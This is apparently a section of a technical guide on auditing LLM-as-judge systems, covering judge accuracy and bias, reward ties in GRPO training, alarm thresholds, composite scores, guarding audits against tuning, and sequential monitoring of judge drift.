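Accuracy is a useful first check when a leaderboard relies on pass-or-fail verdicts. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 versions of judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a phone. The more accurate judges ranked the agents more faithfully (Spearman's rho of 0.89 between accuracy and ranking quality) and made smaller errors when estimating success rates (rho of −0.77 between accuracy and error).

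Judges with equal accuracy can make opposite errors. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts. A judge that wrongly passes ten failures and one that wrongly fails ten successes are both 90% accurate, but the first gives a success rate of 60% and the second 40%. Such errors may not change a leaderboard's ranking if the judge errs in the same way for every agent. The auditor should check this by measuring how far the judge shifts each agent's success rate.

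On leaderboards that compare every system with one fixed reference model, the choice of that model also matters. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues tried 22 reference models on Arena-Hard in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* and found that a poor choice greatly reduced the correlation with human rankings. They favour a middling model. One likely reason is that a very strong reference beats almost every system, which leaves little difference between the systems' win rates. The auditor should keep the reference model fixed and treat any replacement as an intervention.

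### Choosing the best of several answers

*Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for AI research agents, found that judges were less accurate at picking out a verified result when it appeared with several flawed ones than with just one. Some loss is inevitable with more candidates. If a judge is right in 90% of pairs and its errors are independent, it will score the verified result above four flawed ones only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and above seven only 48% of the time. The auditor should test the judge with as many candidates as the deployed system generates.

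The candidate answers used for testing should also come from the same source as those the judge will see in use. Landesberg ran a pilot in which one model wrote all four answers to each prompt. The judge's scores had a pooled correlation of 0.70 with the reference scores, but its choices recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain over random selection. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable.

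### Rewards for training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. It reinforces an answer according to its advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

A uniform rise in the judge's scores cancels out of this formula. If the judge gives every answer in the group the same score, its scores don't affect the ranking. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for rewards that combine a judge's score with a test of whether the answer works.

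Suppose the eight answers in the example form one group. At baseline, F, G and H have advantages of 0.65, 1.09 and 1.53, so training encourages all three. When the scores bunch, H's advantage rises to 2.65 and the other seven answers all get −0.38, so training discourages F and G as much as A. When only A's score rises, A, the worst answer, has the largest advantage, so training reinforces it most strongly.

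Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measure this loss by the share of answer pairs within a group that receive equal rewards, and by the share of groups in which every reward is equal. They trained two small models on medical and scientific questions, using a judge that either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings produced the better trained model in seven of eight comparisons, even though they made the judge's individual verdicts less accurate. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, ratings produced the better model in only three of eight.

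Fewer ties therefore don't guarantee a better reward. Many differences between the trained models were also small, and language models supplied both the labels for measuring accuracy and the final grades, so people might have ranked the trained models differently.

Random noise can also break ties. A judge that picked whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random would tie only 10% of pairs. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, therefore compares the spread of scores between answers to the same prompt with the variance when the judge rescores the same answer. If rescoring accounts for most of the spread, training will mostly follow noise. The report warns that a reward can pass this check and still need testing by experts and in training.

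Some evidence suggests that accuracy matters more for pass-or-fail rewards. In the mobile-agent study, researchers trained one agent with each of four reward sources. The agent's best success rate on the easier tasks was 54.6% with a rule-based checker that was 94.6% accurate, and 45.4% with GPT-5-mini, which was 92.2% accurate. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were both 88.8% accurate, but the agent reached 42.6% with GPT-5.2, which made fewer false passes, and 39.9% with Qwen. On the full set of 116 tasks, the gap between GPT-5.2 and Qwen was 1.5 points, or less than two tasks, so it is weak evidence that false passes do more damage than false failures.

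### From a pattern of results to a diagnosis

In the table, "steady" means the change is no larger than the noise floor. The last five patterns are ambiguous until the auditor takes the next step.

| Pattern | Likely diagnosis | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Validity falls, surviving scores steady | Unusable output on some items | Compare failed and surviving items, compute bounds |
| Most items shift by a similar amount, order steady | General score shift | Check the pass mark, then recalibrate on anchors |
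| One item moves far, the rest steady | Intervention on that item | Rescore it with and without the suspect passage |
| Mean and W1 steady, many pairs trade places | Order change | Check the new order against labels |
| Ties and the commonest score increase, separation falls | Loss of discrimination | Keep the old judge, since recalibration can't help |
| Ties increase, separation steady | Coarser scores, or items that really are alike | Test on close pairs with a known better answer |
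| Many flips, accuracy steady | Gains and losses cancel, perhaps in different groups | Count harmful and helpful flips in each group |
| Agreement with people falls only where they preferred the longer answer | Harm, or removal of a length bias | Have people judge those pairs again |
| Live scores fall, anchors steady | A worse system, harder material, or a judge change that the anchors don't cover | Rescore stored outputs of the same kind |
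| Live and anchor scores both fall | A changed judge, and possibly a worse system too | Score recent outputs with the old judge |

Stored outputs help explain a decline in scores because they can't change. If last month's outputs now get lower scores than they did last month, the judge has changed. If they get the same scores, the decline probably comes from the new outputs or from the questions people are now asking.

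### Setting the alarm level

An auditor can base the alarm level on the noise floor, the cost of a wrong decision or convention.

To set the alarm level by the noise floor, the auditor reruns the unaltered judge many times and raises an alarm if the intervention changes more verdicts than, say, 95% of the reruns did. This keeps false alarms rare, but a change above the noise floor can be harmless. The rule also allows larger changes in unstable judges. A judge that flips 21% of its verdicts on a rerun could flip 20% under an intervention without an alarm, while a judge that normally flips 2% would trigger one at 3%.

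Basing an alarm level on the cost of errors ties it to harm. Suppose a gate checks 10,000 answers a month, and each wrong pass costs $200 to correct and each wrong failure costs $10 to recheck. A new rubric adds 50 wrong passes a month and removes 300 wrong failures. Accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points, but the operator's costs rise by $7,000 a month. If the operator can tolerate only $2,000 a month from extra wrong passes, the limit is ten in 10,000, or 0.1%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below that limit takes about 3,000 labelled answers with no new wrong passes.

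Landesberg derives levels for choosing the best of four answers in a similar way. Recovering 25% of the possible gain is supposed to require a correlation within prompts of about 0.17, recovering 50% a correlation of 0.42, and recovering 75% a correlation of 0.76. The 0.17 level is too low, since the judge in the main experiment had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21%.

Conventional thresholds are the easiest to apply but the hardest to defend. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.867 among four judges, above the conventional threshold of 0.80. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the eight-answer example, alpha between the baseline scores and the uniformly raised scores is 0.91, so the intervention would pass the 0.80 threshold even though it changes a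 verdict at the gate.

A test's results can also vary too much to show whether a judge meets a conventional threshold. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, tested four small models on 49 cases of regulatory compliance and set 70% agreement with the expected answers as the threshold for a reliable judge. The best model reached 69.1%. Changing the order of the questions moved its result by 2.6 points in one test and 11.2 in another, both more than the 0.9 points by which it missed the threshold.

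*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* finds some merit in both rules of thumb and significance tests, but notes that rules of thumb lack a statistical justification and significance tests are doubtful in large samples. It's usually best to set the limit from costs, use it as the margin in an equivalence test, and check against the noise floor that the test can detect a change of that size. If the interval for the change lies wholly beyond the limit, the judge fails. An operator who can't estimate the costs may have to use a convention, such as the thresholds in Zhang and Yang's anchor test, and should say so.

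### One composite score or several measures

A composite score gives an operator choosing among ten judges a way to rank them. Fixing the weights in advance stops anyone from picking the most flattering measure afterwards. The weights also let others challenge the operator's priorities.

The main objection to averaging several measures is that a good result on one can hide a failure on another. For example, an auditor might average the validity rate, Spearman's rho and 1 − W1/9, where 9 is the largest possible W1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

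| | Uniform rise | One answer raised | Two exchanged | Scores bunched | Scores missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

With a pass mark of 0.75, the auditor would approve both a judge that gives seven of eight answers the same score and a judge that fails to score three of the eight. The Evaluation Robustness Score and the safety-judge composite discussed earlier also combine different kinds of failure into one number.

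Dussert's framework for choosing which model handles a request combines the two approaches. It calculates a weighted score but excludes any model that falls below a minimum on any single criterion. In the example above, minimums of 0.98 for validity and 0.90 for rho would exclude every column except the uniform rise. The weighted score would then rank only the judges that passed every minimum.

Setting several minimums also makes it more likely that a sound judge will fail. If a sound judge has a 5% chance of missing each of five independent minimums, it has a 23% chance of missing at least one. The auditor can allow for this with Holm's method or by retesting a judge that narrowly misses a minimum. Even when a leaderboard needs a single number, the report should include the separate measures so that readers can apply other weights.

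### When someone tunes an intervention to pass the audit

Published limits let operators prepare for an audit, but they also show a manipulator how large an intervention can be without exceeding them. In the steering study described earlier, an intervention that met limits on validity and rho still had a W1 of 3.43 points. Rubric changes can also pass an audit while doing harm elsewhere, and *When Rubrics Backfire* notes that aggregate measures make such harm hard to detect.

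Tuning can happen without bad intent. Suppose an operator tests 20 equally good rubrics on the same items and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. If each estimate has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the chosen rubric will look about 3.7 points better than it is. The operator should test it again on items not used to choose it.

Held-out items also help against deliberate tuning, provided the manipulator can't see them or query the audit repeatedly. Even a pass or fail result reveals something about the hidden items, so the auditor should limit the number of attempts and replace the items regularly. Mixing audit calls into ordinary traffic makes it harder for a manipulator to treat them differently.

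Held-out items from the same benchmark won't expose harm that occurs only on other material. To detect that harm, the auditor needs undisclosed slices, which are groups of items that share a topic, language or type of answer and that the operator doesn't know about in advance. If an intervention affects 1% of real traffic, a random sample of 300 items has a 95% chance of including at least one affected item, but one item is rarely enough to establish a pattern. An auditor would need a random sample of about 5,000 to get 50 affected items, but one who suspects the right topic can collect 50 directly.

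Using several measures narrows a manipulator's options further. A limit on W1 alone allows any exchange of scores between items, and adding a limit on the mean absolute paired change rules out large exchanges. But extra measures calculated on the same known items don't show what happens on other items, so they can't replace hidden slices.

Keeping the items secret makes the audit harder for outsiders to check. A reasonable compromise is to publish the measures and limits before the audit and release the items once new ones have replaced them.

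### Monitoring a judge over time

Repeating a test over time raises the chance of at least one false alarm, just as making many comparisons at once does. With thirty independent tests at the 5% level, that chance is 79%. Tests on overlapping data are not independent, but frequent checking still raises the chance well above 5%.

Li measured this problem on simulated streams of 1,200 items in which the judge periodically rescored human-labelled anchors. When the judge did not change, a common z-test repeated after every new anchor score raised a false alarm in 75% of streams on one data set and 67% on the other. In streams where the judge did change, 16 of 60 alarms on the first data set came before the change.

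For a small number of planned checks, the operator can divide the error rate among them. With 52 weekly tests in a year, each would use a threshold of about 0.001. Li's method instead allows checks at any time. It works like a gambler who bets that the judge has changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, which each anchor score multiplies:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(g₀ − g)]

Here g is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled from 0 to 1, and g₀ is the average gap at the start. The gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing the new score. In this version, the gambler bets that the judge has become stricter. A second version reverses the sign to bet on leniency.

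If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches L to 1/L, no matter how often anyone checks. Five scoring criteria and two directions make ten bets, so raising an alarm when any bet's wealth reaches 100 keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 10%.

Suppose the judge becomes 0.1 points stricter on a scale from 0 to 1, which lowers g by 0.05. With a stake of 1, wealth grows by about 5% per anchor score and reaches 100 after about 95 scores. Variation between anchors slows this growth, and a larger stake can speed it up.

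This method raised a false alarm in 3% of unchanged streams. A more carefully calibrated conventional detector, which needed 60 unchanged streams to set its threshold, also kept false alarms below 10%. However, it detected one real version change only 8% of the time on the first data set and 40% on the second.

Since only a changed judge can move the anchor scores, Li adds a second monitor on the live scores to detect a decline in the system. A rule then combines the two monitors into one of three verdicts:

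- none, if neither monitor raises an alarm
- judge, if the anchor alarm comes before the live alarm, or no more than a set number of items after it
- system, if the live alarm comes and no anchor alarm follows within that number of items

The waiting period, called the guard window, matters because a stricter judge can set off the live alarm first. In 120 runs where the judge received stricter instructions, a window of 50 items led to 29 wrong "system" verdicts, and a window of 300 led to 10. On a second data set, where the stricter instructions lowered scores further, the errors fell from 5 to none. A longer window also means the operator must wait longer before blaming the system.

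There must also be enough anchors, rescored often enough, to detect a change in the judge quickly. In a test on the first data set, the judge's scores were artificially lowered by 0.25. With 200 anchors and one rescoring per five live items, none of the 60 runs ended with the drop wrongly attributed to the system. With 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 live items, 48 of the 60 did. That error could lead an operator to roll back a healthy product.

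Half of the 120 runs with stricter instructions also included a real decline in the system. Li's rule counts "judge" as the correct verdict for these runs, because a changed judge makes the live alarm untrustworthy. After a "judge" verdict, the operator therefore has to restore or recalibrate the judge and check the system again.

Pooling topics can hide a change in one of them. When the system got slightly worse on one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, while separate monitors for each topic did. Li's anchor monitor pools topics, so it could miss a judge change confined to one topic. The human labels can also become outdated if the standard of quality changes, and people then need to label the anchors again.

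### A reporting checklist

- The use of the scores, the decision that depends on them and any pass mark
- The judge's version, prompt, rubric, settings and parser, and the dates of the runs
- The number and source of the items, and the share near the pass mark or at the top score
- The validity rate before and after retries, the rule for missing verdicts and the resulting bounds
- The primary measure with its interval, and the noise floors of the baseline and altered judges
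- Flips in each direction, new ties, and harmful flips with the source of the labels
- Separate results for each kind of material
- Each alarm level, the reason for it and the date when the auditor fixed it
- The number of rubrics, versions or other interventions tried before the final one, and the number of times anyone checked the results
- The items kept secret and the date when the auditor will release them
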